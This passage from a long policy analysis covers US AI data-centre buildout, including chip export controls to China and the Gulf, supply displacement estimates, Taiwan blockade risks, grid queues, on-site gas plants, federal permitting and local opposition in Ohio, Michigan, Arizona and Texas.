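| Processor wafers | 4-nanometre | 4-nanometre | 3-nanometre | TSMC's 4- and 3-nanometre nodes have 85–90% of their tools in common |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L | CoWoS-L | Some equipment, but different interposers |
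| Memory | HBM3e, 8 layers | HBM3e, 8 layers | HBM4 | The H200 and B200 use the same stacks; Rubin's memory shares factory lines at SK Hynix and Micron |

Nvidia rejects this argument. "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," a spokesperson said in 2025, according to Gizmodo. The company also called it "categorically false" that the H20 had reduced its supply of other chips. That is believable for chips it had already made, but much less so for new production, because TSMC was already short of capacity in 2025. That November, TSMC's chief executive said demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times what the company could supply, according to the Institute for Progress.

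CSIS defends exports by arguing that the H200 and Rubin have separate supply chains and that Nvidia has no practical way to move production between them. The two chips do use different processes, memory and packaging, so a switch takes time. But TSMC regularly converts 5-nanometre equipment, which also makes 4-nanometre chips, to the 3-nanometre node. CSIS also compares the H200 only with Rubin and leaves out Blackwell, which competes most directly with the H200. It also wrongly names TSMC as the supplier of the H200's memory.

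Nvidia's decisions are stronger evidence than either side's technical argument. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had stopped making H200s for China and moved its capacity at TSMC to Rubin, according to The Standard. One person familiar with the plans mentioned "a supply shortage of the more advanced products", All About Industries reported. If the supply chains were separate, Nvidia would have had no capacity to move. It may have moved its bookings rather than specific machines, but American customers would benefit either way.

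The chip analysis firm TechInsights also found, in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), that extra Chinese demand competes directly with demand from existing customers. The Institute for Progress is therefore right about new production, though its estimate of the loss is a maximum.

### From exported chips to megawatts

Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026 before it paused production. Each H200 uses six stacks of memory and each B200 uses eight, so if memory was the scarcest component, the same supply could have gone into 187,500 B200s. At about 1.9 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, the power forgone is:

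250,000 × 6/8 × 1.9 kilowatts = about 356 megawatts

The loss would have been smaller if wafers had been scarcer than memory. An H200 has one large processor die and a B200 has two, so the wafers for 250,000 H200s could have made only 125,000 B200s, about 238 megawatts' worth. The 250,000 H200s therefore displaced the equivalent of 29 to 43% of the computing equipment at Abilene, depending on whether wafers or memory was scarcer.

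The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power. At that share, American sites would have received between 180 and 270 megawatts of the chips. They would also have needed somewhere to run them. Earlier delivery does not help a campus like Hyperion, whose first buildings are waiting for power plants.

How much computing power the world loses also depends on which component limits chip production. The Institute for Progress calculates that for each H200 made for China, American customers lose 1.7 times the computing power that China gains, assuming that memory is the limit and suppliers can't make more of it. If wafers are the limit, the ratio falls to about 1.1.

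Larger exports would have mattered much more. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered over two million H200s by January 2026. If Nvidia had supplied two million, with 700,000 from stock, making the other 1.3 million would have displaced 1.2 to 1.9 gigawatts of Blackwells. The upper figure is about as much as the largest American campuses are expected to add in 2027. The January rule would have prevented exports on that scale, because it caps the total at about 800,000 to one million chips.

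Read literally, the certification is stricter than the cap, because it rules out exporting almost any newly made H200 while American customers are waiting for Blackwells and Rubins. But an exporter can't know what TSMC would otherwise have done with the capacity, so BIS would have to ask TSMC and the memory makers itself. BIS says it will routinely check exporters' certifications, though the rule gives no method for deciding whether a sale diverts capacity.

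Beijing has limited the trade more than the certification has. Chinese customs officials told agents in January that H200s were not permitted, according to CSIS, and the government later let only a few companies import them. In mid-March Huang announced that production would restart, but Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). It still sold $2.4 billion of weaker chips in China in its latest quarter. That is a small amount for a company that expected in March to sell at least $1 trillion of Blackwells and Rubins through 2027.

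Smuggling may have diverted more chips from American campuses than legal sales have. AIAIAI.FYI reported that SemiAnalysis data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If that figure is IT power, it is nearly twice the size of Abilene. The chips arrived over an unstated period, some possibly when chips were easier to get, so American buyers might not have wanted all of them. Still, better enforcement could free more chips than a tighter limit on H200s that China isn't buying.

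### Campuses in the Gulf

A one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi needs as many chips as one in Texas, and its developers want the same new models. The largest foreign project is a planned five-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates. It includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site that the Emirati company G42 is to build and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. One gigawatt would take about 300,000 Rubin chips.

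In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Those chips would fill about 0.95 gigawatts of capacity each year if they were Blackwells, or 1.5 to 1.8 gigawatts if they were Rubins, several times the capacity that the 250,000 H200s for China displaced. Approvals have been much smaller. In November 2025 the Department of Commerce authorised up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Together these chips would fill about 130 megawatts.

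BIS can slow these projects by withholding licences, but the January rule's protection for American orders applies only to exports to China and Macau. Once a Gulf buyer has a licence, Nvidia can fill its order before one from a campus in Ohio. The November rule also exempts American-headquartered buyers in the five newly restricted countries, so companies such as Microsoft can keep installing chips in Malaysian data centres without a licence.

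Supporters of the Gulf campuses point out that American companies will use many of the chips, and that the Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large as their own. OpenAI gains computing power wherever its chips are. But the promise doesn't help with the chip shortage, because a matching campus in the United States would need chips as well. The better argument is that if American sites don't have enough electricity, a Gulf campus can start using chips sooner, and American campuses couldn't use those chips until new power plants opened.

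### Should American buyers come first?

The GAIN AI Act, which members of Congress proposed in 2025, would have given American customers priority in buying scarce chips. According to Tom's Hardware, an early version would have required exporters of advanced chips to show that American customers didn't want the chips, that they had no backlog of American orders, and that the sale would not delay domestic shipments or harm American companies abroad. This version covered sales to every foreign country, including allies, so it would have restricted sales to the Gulf campuses as well as to China.

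By November 2025 the bill was aimed at China and other countries under American arms embargoes. White House officials still urged Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Nvidia argued that American buyers were getting their chips on time and that the bill would make the country less competitive. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence bill, but BIS included a test similar to the bill's in its January rule for China.

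A priority rule would be most useful during a severe shortage, but it would also be hardest to run then. With every product sold out for months, nearly every export would delay somebody's order. The early version could have amounted to a ban on exporting Nvidia's best chips, giving foreign customers a strong reason to look for other suppliers. CSIS objects more generally to officials directing a company's production. That objection has some force against a worldwide rule, but less against one limited to China, because the U.S. government already decides whether each sale there can go ahead.

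Congress is now close to passing three other measures as part of the annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed from congressional leaders on 3 December 2026, Faisal reported. None of them was law yet:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
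- The Chip Security Act would have the Department of Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China, including machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

BIS already refuses most Blackwell sales to China, so the Overwatch ban would free few chips at first. It would mainly stop the administration from loosening its Blackwell policy as it loosened its H200 policy. The Chip Security Act could free more chips if tracking reduces smuggling. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, and Nvidia has begun requiring smaller cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its tracking software.

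The MATCH Act might help TSMC get equipment by freeing machines that ASML would otherwise sell to China, which ASML expects to provide about 20% of its 2026 revenue. These would be older kinds of lithography machine, because ASML can't sell its EUV machines in China. TSMC uses the older kinds for most of the layers in a 3-nanometre chip, but extra machines would increase its output only if it were short of them.

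### China's controls on materials

Other governments restrict exports too. Taiwan limits the technology that TSMC can take abroad. China controls several materials that chipmakers and their suppliers use. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to seven rare-earth elements and magnets that contain them.

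China's broadest controls came in October 2025 and covered foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips. After Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, China suspended those controls until 10 November 2026 and the gallium and germanium ban until 27 November 2026, but kept the April licence requirements.

These materials play a limited role in AI processors, which are mostly silicon. Gallium is more important in power electronics, and germanium in optical fibre. Taiwan's economy ministry said in October 2025 that it expected no significant effect on chipmaking, because Taiwan's factories used different rare earths from those on China's new list. TSMC kept expanding its advanced output while the April licences were in force, which suggests the ministry was right, at least in the short term.

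A long cut-off would probably affect machinery before it affected chips. Lithography machines contain rare-earth magnets, and the chambers where chipmakers etch wafers often have coatings made with yttrium, one of the seven elements. Manufacturers also use yttrium to protect the blades of gas turbines, which many American campuses need for power. Spare parts would delay the damage, but a fab can't run for long once they run out.

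China's export controls have also affected the chip supply through diplomacy. In 2025 the White House said it had eased limits on chip sales to China partly because China had eased its limits on rare-earth magnets. Beijing can therefore use magnets to bargain for chips. When Nvidia has to make new chips for China instead of selling existing stock, it uses some of the capacity that would otherwise fill orders for American campuses.

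## What would a crisis over Taiwan do to the American projects?

If ships and aircraft couldn't leave Taiwan, American campuses would probably stop receiving new AI chips within about three months. Campuses already running would continue with the chips they have. The roughly 29 gigawatts of capacity not yet switched on would have to wait, because factories in Arizona can make some of the processors but can't yet package them.

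### How much is in Taiwan

TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced logic capacity lower, at 62%. That 2024 figure covers all advanced processors, presumably including those Intel and Samsung make for their own products, so it understates how much AI campuses depend on the island.

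Even 90% is too low for the newest campuses. Every Rubin processor is made in Taiwan, because TSMC runs no 3-nanometre fab anywhere else, and nearly all of them are packaged there too. TSMC has 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026), and one running fab in Arizona.

Buying from another chip designer wouldn't help much. Sherry Hsiao notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that AMD's Helios system also relies on Taiwanese companies and OpenAI chose TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first in-house chip. Nvidia's Rubin platform has 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, so American server factories would run short of other parts as well as processors.

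### The first year of a blockade

A blockade could begin quietly, with China announcing a new customs authority and insisting on inspecting everything that enters or leaves Taiwan, its coast guard in front and its navy nearby. Bloomberg Economics expects that a full blockade would exhaust chip stocks outside Taiwan within weeks. American AI campuses might have a little longer, since some finished chips would already be in racks or on their way to server factories. TSMC reported 87 days of inventory in July 2026, but most of that is probably unfinished work inside its Taiwanese plants.

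| Time since exports stopped | Running campuses | Campuses waiting for chips |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks | Work normally | Receive servers already outside Taiwan |
| One to three months | Start saving spare parts | Deliveries dry up |
| Rest of the first year | Slowly lose chips to faults | Builders finish halls that stand empty |
| After exports resume | Compete for replacements | Wait months if the fabs are intact, years if they aren't |

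Chip faults would slowly reduce the capacity of campuses already running. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 Nvidia H100s, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. The true loss would be smaller, because technicians can get many faulty chips working again.

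Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, so the fabs might stop before they ran out of room to store chips. Gas generates close to half of the island's electricity, and the required gas reserve was about 11 days' supply in 2025. According to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026), Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, warned that an interruption to Taiwan's energy could devastate the world economy, while the economy ministry defended the supply chain as resilient.

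Some evidence supports the ministry. The Strait of Hormuz, the route for Qatar's gas, closed in 2026 after the Iran war began, yet TSMC's revenue rose 12% in the second quarter. But Taiwan could still buy gas from Australia and the United States. A blockade would stop those shipments too, which supports the claim in the title of Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026).

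The damage to the campuses would depend heavily on when the crisis began. A year-long halt in chip supply starting in January 2027 would affect about 1.9 gigawatts of additions at the largest sites. The same halt starting in January 2028 would affect more than nine gigawatts. At Epoch AI's price for land and buildings, nine gigawatts of empty halls would cost about $108 billion and earn little or nothing.

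In Ohio, OpenAI might owe rent on halls it couldn't fill with chips, unless its lease excuses it. If OpenAI then defaulted, Nvidia would face claims on its guarantee while having almost nothing to sell. Owners of campuses already running could fare better, because chips like theirs would become much scarcer. But a deep recession would reduce what their customers could pay.

A war would be worse than a blockade because it would affect the rest of the region. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and fighting could close its shipping routes. China would probably also stop exporting the older types of chips it makes, which control power supplies and cooling equipment. Without them, developers might struggle to finish even the buildings.

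### Could Arizona fill the gap?

Arizona's fabs could make enough processors for a useful number of campuses. The estimate below again assumes that each fab makes 25,000 wafers a month and that Apple takes about 14,000 of the first fab's monthly output.

One wafer yields about 21 Blackwell chips if 70% of the dies work. At 1.9 kilowatts per chip, the GPUs for one gigawatt require about 25,000 wafers. Patel's estimate of the wafers needed for a complete Rubin system is about four times what its GPUs alone should need. Applying the same ratio to Blackwell gives a cautious figure of 100,000 wafers per gigawatt.

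| Source | Wafers a year | AI capacity they could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 1, after Apple's share | 132,000 | 1.3 GW of Blackwell |
| Fab 1, if AI took everything | 300,000 | 3 GW of Blackwell |
| Fab 2 at full output, probably in 2028 | 300,000 | 5.5 GW of Rubin |

If both fabs made only AI chips, they could supply enough for about 8.5 gigawatts of capacity in 2028, nearly as much as the largest campuses are expected to add. AI projects wouldn't get all of the output, because Apple, carmakers and the armed forces would want the same wafers.

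But the dies would still need packaging. TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona may not open until 2028, and until then dies from Phoenix would pile up unpackaged. Intel does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but Nvidia would first have to redesign its package for Intel and test it. The packaging company Amkor is building a plant in Arizona, but it also expects to start production in about 2028. For the next two years, finishing a packaging plant early would protect the campuses more than starting another fab.

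Memory would still have to come from abroad. That would be manageable if only Taiwan were blockaded, because South Korea could keep shipping, but much harder in a regional war. SK Hynix's packaging plant in Indiana is still under construction.

### What it would cost the world

Bloomberg Economics estimated the effect of a blockade and a war on output in the first year:

| | Blockade | US-China war |
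|---|---|---|
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6%, or $10.6 trillion |
| United States | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| China | −8.9% | −11% |
| Taiwan | −12.5% | −40% |
| Output of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |
| US-China trade | 50% tariffs | None |

The model assumes that output in industries that use chips falls in line with the supply of chips. This may overstate the losses for products whose makers hold large stocks or can find substitutes, and understate them for products that need a Taiwanese chip nobody else makes. If every chip-dependent industry stopped completely, a war would cost the world more than 15% of GDP.

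The estimates assume that both crises last a year, mostly for simplicity. Bloomberg's analysts think a war of a few months is plausible, and that someone would break or lift a blockade much sooner than a year. But their model could also underestimate the losses, because it leaves out the loss of Chinese minerals and magnets and may understate a crash in AI shares. TSMC's ten biggest customers were together worth $14 trillion, so a fall of a third in their value would cost shareholders about $4.7 trillion.

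Bloomberg gives both war and a full blockade a low probability for now. The most likely of its five scenarios is rising tension without a major crisis, which would cut world GDP by 0.2% and barely affect most campuses. The less likely scenarios still matter to lenders because a blockade would hit every project at once, so owning sites in several states would give no protection.

### The silicon shield

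The journalist Craig Addison introduced the idea of a "silicon shield" in 2000, arguing that China would hold back from attacking Taiwan because a halt in chipmaking would cripple the world economy, including China's. Many people in Taiwan also expect the chips to secure American help. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) extends the question of deterrence to ASML's lithography machines.

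The estimated losses partly support the idea. In a blockade, China would lose about 9% of its GDP, nearly three times the American share. But Hsiao argues that Beijing wants unification for political reasons, regardless of the economic gains or losses. Xi Jinping has tied his personal legacy to it. If Beijing puts unification ahead of the economy, the threat of economic loss is a weaker deterrent.

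American help is no more certain. Donald Trump said during his 2024 campaign that Taiwan should pay for its defence, and he has since returned to the traditional policy of not saying whether the United States would fight. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting TSMC's factories can't justify a war with a nuclear-armed China. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that David Feith, a former White House official, considers Taiwan's role in AI irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. But he told a Taipei forum that too little spending on asymmetric defence would be a concern, meaning cheap weapons, such as mines and mobile missiles, that help a small force resist a large one.

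People disagree about whether the Arizona fabs weaken or strengthen Taiwan's "silicon shield". Critics in Taiwan fear that Americans will care less about the island once they can make their own chips. Goldstein fears the reverse, that TSMC's investment will give the United States a larger economic interest in defending Taiwan, and suggests the investment may come to look like "a large bribe".

Taiwan's government replies that most of the industry is staying. Kung Ming-hsin, the economy minister, counted 16 planned fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and said that, however many the United States builds, "it won't be that many" (Tseng, Lin and Chao, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). Raymond Greene, head of the American office in Taipei, said Taiwan's chip output was on course to nearly double between 2023 and 2026, according to Focus Taiwan.

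The planned plant counts support Kung's view. If TSMC builds the 13 plants it has announced in Taiwan and all 12 in Arizona, Taiwan will have 32 advanced plants. Reaching half of the chip market by the time Trump leaves office, as he has said the United States could, would require American fabs that nobody has begun building. Until at least 2030, the United States will remain too dependent on Taiwan for the Arizona plants to weaken the shield much. The critics have a better case over a longer period, particularly if Arizona gets its own packaging and close to a third of TSMC's newest capacity.

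### Taiwan's rule on new technology

Taiwan also uses the law to keep its lead. An older rule required overseas fabs to stay at least two generations behind those in Taiwan. Kuo Jyh-huei, then economy minister, dismissed such limits as "old-time rules" and said companies should decide for themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad*.

Taiwan's government soon changed course. An amended law lets it reject or cancel overseas investments that would harm national security or the economy, Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* reported. The premier confirmed that the law was essentially about TSMC, according to heise online's *Now official*. Officials first planned an "N-1" rule, which would let TSMC take abroad any process one generation behind its newest. They later chose a stricter "N-2" rule, which requires a gap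 of two generations. Lin Faa-jeng, a deputy science minister, said TSMC could export its 1.6-nanometre process only after developing a 1.4- or 1.2-nanometre one in Taiwan, TVBS News reported.

Whether Arizona's next fabs comply depends on how officials count A16, the 1.6-nanometre process. It is closely related to N2 but supplies power through the back of the chip.

| Fab | Process and date | Newest in Taiwan by then | Generations behind, if A16 counts | If A16 doesn't count |
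|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 2 | N3, 2027 | A16 | Two | One |
| Fab 3 | N2, perhaps late 2028 | A14 | Two | One |

In Lin's example, A16 counts as a separate generation, which would make both fabs legal. The rule could cause more trouble for Fab 5 if TSMC uses that fab for A14. TSMC describes the A13 and A12 processes it plans for 2029 as extensions of A14. If officials agree with that description, A14 could remain the newest generation, and stay in Taiwan, into the 2030s.

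The rule has changed little so far, because TSMC already starts each new process in Taiwan, close to its development engineers. AI companies can also tolerate a delay better than phone makers can. Rubin, for example, uses the 3-nanometre node even though 2-nanometre production began in 2025. The rule matters more as a veto Taiwan could use if Washington pushed TSMC to move faster.

### Would an American lead tempt Beijing?

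The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in 2025 that China would lose less than the United States if TSMC's fabs stopped, because American export controls keep China from getting the company's best AI chips. If AI looked likely to give the United States a decisive advantage, disabling TSMC would be one way for China to prevent it.

Hsiao thinks the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing, whose claim to the island is far older. She notes that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries for advanced chips, which would be odd if China wanted Taiwan for its fabs. This is good evidence that Beijing isn't trying to capture TSMC. It is a weaker reply to Thompson, because a China that no longer used TSMC would have even less to lose by shutting it down.

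But a blockade would be a poor way to catch up. American companies would keep the chips they had already installed, and the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing power. China would give up nearly a tenth of its GDP to stop that lead from growing. It has already shown that it could slow American campuses by withholding magnets and rare earths, at far less expense to its economy. A large lead in AI could also strengthen the American forces that China would have to face.

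An American lead in AI therefore probably adds only a little to the risk of a crisis over Taiwan, which comes mainly from politics. The danger would be greatest if China's leaders believed that the next year or two of AI progress would settle the contest, because they might then accept losses that would otherwise deter them. Arizona would offer little protection in that case, because its packaging plants and newer fabs would not be ready in time.

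## What besides chips and money delays or stops a campus?

Electricity is probably the most common cause of long delays, while local governments are the most likely to stop a project. Federal permits matter less, because most campuses are on private land and need few of them. Local opposition has stopped dozens of data centre projects since the start of 2025, but not yet any of the giant campuses under construction.

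### The queue for the grid

Connecting a data centre to the grid often takes longer than the 12 to 18 months needed to build it. The utility first has to study whether its lines and power plants could serve the campus when demand is highest. If they couldn't, the campus can't run at full power until new ones are built. Each study assumes that the projects earlier in the queue will go ahead. When one drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it.

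New power plants also have to wait to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical plant completed in 2023 took about five years from its connection request to commercial operation, up from less than two years in 2008.

Speculative requests make the queues longer, because developers often ask several utilities to supply the same project and build wherever they get power first. By late 2025, large users had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, for more than 200 gigawatts, while the highest demand it had ever served was about 85 gigawatts.

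AEP Ohio shortened its queue of data centres waiting for power with a new tariff, which state regulators approved in 2025. New data centres have to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Requests in central Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to about 13. Some of the developers who left may have had real projects and too little money, but most of the lost 17 gigawatts was probably speculative.

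Campuses could also connect sooner if they agreed to use less power at peak times. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, mostly through reductions lasting a couple of hours. The four-hour battery that SpaceX plans in Arizona could cover most interruptions of that length.

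Waiting for power is expensive once the buildings are up. At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, the wait would leave about $13 billion of land and buildings for the first 1.1 gigawatts largely idle for two years, based on Epoch AI's price for land and buildings.

### Building a power plant instead

At least three of the seven Stargate sites will generate their own power from gas to avoid waiting for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI. The gas plants planned for Ohio would cost $3.6 billion per gigawatt of generation, or about $4.5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, adding 12% to Epoch AI's estimated cost of a campus.

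That can still be worth the price. At the average rate in SB Energy's contracts, an idle one-gigawatt building loses about $2.4 billion a year in rent. If it already contains chips that last five years, they lose another $5.2 billion in value each year. In that case, the power plant would pay for itself if it let the campus open about seven months sooner. If the tenant hadn't yet bought the chips, the campus would have to open a little under two years sooner. These figures leave out the plant's fuel, but a campus on the grid has to buy electricity too.

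The developer also has to get the turbines. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the large ones. GE Vernova ended 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts and planned to build about 20 gigawatts a year, so a new customer had to wait roughly four years. Campuses also need transformers, whether or not they use the grid. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large one at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, about twice the time it takes to build a data centre.

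Developers can reserve equipment before they have a site, but they can lose money if their plans change. SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge for giving up its reservations. Developers can also use smaller machines, which are easier to get but burn more fuel for the same power. SpaceX has applied for air permits for 35 mobile gas turbines at its Texas campus, with a combined output of about 750 megawatts, according to *Musk seeking tax breaks for $24B data center in SpaceX’s hometown* (Hiar and Webb, 2026).

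A campus with a private power plant can avoid the wait for a grid connection but still be delayed by permits. SemiAnalysis reported a permitting impasse at the site that Stack Infrastructure is developing for Oracle, almost certainly the Stargate campus in New Mexico. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, later stepped in, but SemiAnalysis now expects the site to slip to 2029. Epoch AI's cautious completion date for that campus is no earlier than its dates for the grid-powered Stargate sites in Michigan and Wisconsin, so there is no sign yet that private power has saved time there.

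### What the federal government can speed up

Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 to speed up federal approvals for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million. He directed agencies to exempt more of these projects from environmental review, let them use the FAST-41 permitting programme and offer them federal land. The order replaced Joe Biden's order from that January, which had also offered land.

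FAST-41 is mainly a scheduling system. A federal council gets the agencies involved in a project to agree on a timetable, publishes it and tracks whether they keep to it. Opponents have two years to sue over a permit instead of the usual six. But the agencies still apply the same environmental laws, so the programme can shorten the waits between steps more easily than the steps themselves.

SB Energy's application to the council for its Ohio campus, *Portsmouth Data Center*, covers only one permit. The company needs the Army Corps of Engineers to approve the effects of construction on streams and wetlands on its private land, and applied for that approval in May 2026. The Fish and Wildlife Service also has to consider the effect on bats, including the northern long-eared bat. The Corps has added data centres to a faster general permit, but that permit covers the loss of no more than half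 an acre of water or wetland, so it is of little use for a 2,700-acre campus.

Faster federal reviews can save years when a project needs a full environmental impact statement. These statements took four and a half years on average in the 2010s, and Congress set a two-year limit in 2023. But a campus on private land often doesn't need one. It is more likely to be held up waiting for county zoning approval, a state air permit or a utility contract, none of which the president can grant.

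Federal land has produced one large project so far. The Department of Energy listed 16 possible sites for AI data centres in April 2025 and chose four to go first. The project is at Portsmouth, Ohio, a listed site that was not among the four, where SB Energy has since leased land. The department had wanted data centres on its land to be operating by the end of 2027, but OpenAI doesn't expect its first capacity in Ohio until 2028. The site's main benefit may be the old plant's strong grid connection, which existed before the federal programme.

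### When a town can say no

Whether a local government can stop a data centre depends heavily on how early it acts. Lordstown, Ohio, acted just in time. In October 2025, Bristolville 25, a developer unconnected with Stargate, asked the village to review its plans, and the council banned data centres two weeks later. The developer sued, and the Ohio Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the village a year later, according to the Marietta Times' *Ohio Supreme Court* (2026).

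While the case was going on, Lordstown's council replaced its permanent ban with a temporary moratorium on new permits, one of more than 100 in Ohio. The latest 180-day extension began on 5 July, according to The Vindicator's *Lordstown extends data center moratorium* (2026), so it runs out around New Year. The Vindicator's *Lordstown officials hail court decision on data centers* (2026) reported that the village's lawyer wants to continue the moratorium into 2027 while officials finish new zoning rules. The original ban exempted buildings already under construction, but it isn't clear whether the cleared land at the Stargate site would have counted.

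Trenton, another Ohio town, may have acted too late to stop a large data centre. On 3 November 2026 about 80% of its voters backed a ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, but Prologis, a property company, was already building a 250-megawatt one there with the city's approval. Prologis sued nine days after the vote, arguing that its permits and spending gave it a right to finish (Giella 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). If it wins, a developer with permits and a half-finished building will be fairly safe from a later vote in Ohio. If it loses, lenders will have to worry about local elections for much longer.

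An early refusal by the township board did not stop the Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan. The board voted against rezoning farmland for it in September 2025. The developer and landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land, and the board settled rather than risk an expensive defeat. Fortune (2026) reported that construction of the $16 billion project began within weeks of the refusal.

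Other Michigan officials have since complained that they can't keep data centres out, and residents have struggled to get recall votes against officials onto the ballot, according to *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026). An Oracle executive has admitted that the industry handled the Saline project badly. Campaigners now expect a statewide moratorium from incoming governor Jocelyn Benson, according to *Data center news* (Blitchok, 2026). Opposition that failed to stop one campus may therefore make later ones harder to build.

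### The votes on 9 December

Small commissions will vote on both of SpaceX's new campuses on 9 December. The vote in Cochise County, Arizona, matters more because SpaceX can't build there without a land-use permit. The planning commission's decision will be final unless somebody appeals to the county's Board of Supervisors.

County staff recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center with 13 conditions (De Leon, 2026, *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions*). Before each of the four phases, SpaceX would need letters from two local power cooperatives on the available supply, and no phase could connect without the cooperatives' confirmation. In return, SpaceX could build higher than the usual rules allow, cover half the site and work around the clock.

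The county received more than 1,000 comments, which staff called "overwhelmingly opposed". Letters against the project fill 2,672 pages and letters in favour fill 216, though page counts are a poor measure of how many people hold a view. Staff concluded that some dust and noise would be unavoidable. Arizona's wildlife agency wanted SpaceX to avoid building from October to March, when tens of thousands of sandhill cranes winter nearby. This restriction would have halved the construction season, and staff left it out of the conditions.

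Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, asked the commission to wait for state and federal reviews before voting on SpaceX's data center. SpaceX replied that other agencies would decide those matters later and that this vote would not turn on the power, according to De Leon (2026), in *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter*. De Leon also reports that the Cochise County supervisors voted 3–0 to tell Mayes that her request deserved "no more consideration than any other letter from a private citizen" living outside the county. Approval looks likely, since the supervisors would hear any appeal.

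SpaceX's request for about 600 more acres could still give opponents an argument. Residents complain that it came too late for them to comment, according to Focal News' *SpaceX Expands Cochise County Data Center Request to 1,300 Acres* (2026).

The city commission of Starbase, Texas, will vote on exempting the campus from all city property tax for ten years. Two of the three commissioners work for SpaceX, including the mayor, who is a vice president there, according to *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives* (Greenwood, 2026). The land used to belong to the neighbouring city of Brownsville. Sean reported that Brownsville released it, SpaceX committed $220 million to Brownsville's water systems, and Starbase then annexed the land.

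SpaceX had less success in Cameron County, whose government it doesn't dominate. The county's commissioners voted 3–2 against even discussing a similar exemption from county tax, according to *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center* (Edwards, 2026). Being denied a tax break makes a campus less profitable but doesn't prevent its construction.

### Electricity bills and water

Residents have good reason to worry about electricity bills. PJM, whose grid covers all or part of thirteen states, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available. All the plants get the same price, so extra demand from data centres raises the cost for every customer. The auction for the year from June 2025 cost $14.7 billion, and PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion of that. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people PJM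 serves, although businesses pay part of it.

A developer can pay for all its own power lines and still raise its neighbours' bills. Adding as much generation as the campus uses is a more complete remedy, which is a good argument for requiring new power plants. In Arizona, SpaceX says it would pay the two cooperatives a combined $460 million a year at most once the campus was complete, in addition to paying for the grid upgrades. Whether that protects other customers will depend on the power contract.

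Water is an easier problem for developers to solve. A one-gigawatt campus that evaporated water at a common industry rate of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour would use nearly 16 billion litres a year. At least six of the seven Stargate sites will use closed-loop cooling, which removes most of that demand but slightly increases the need for power.

The Cochise County conditions would ban new wells for the campus and the use of groundwater for cooling. The nearby city of Willcox also wants SpaceX to offset twice the water it uses by paying farmers to pump less. The offset seems sensible in a dry valley where the county's zoning rules don't limit a project's water use.

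### How many projects has opposition stopped?

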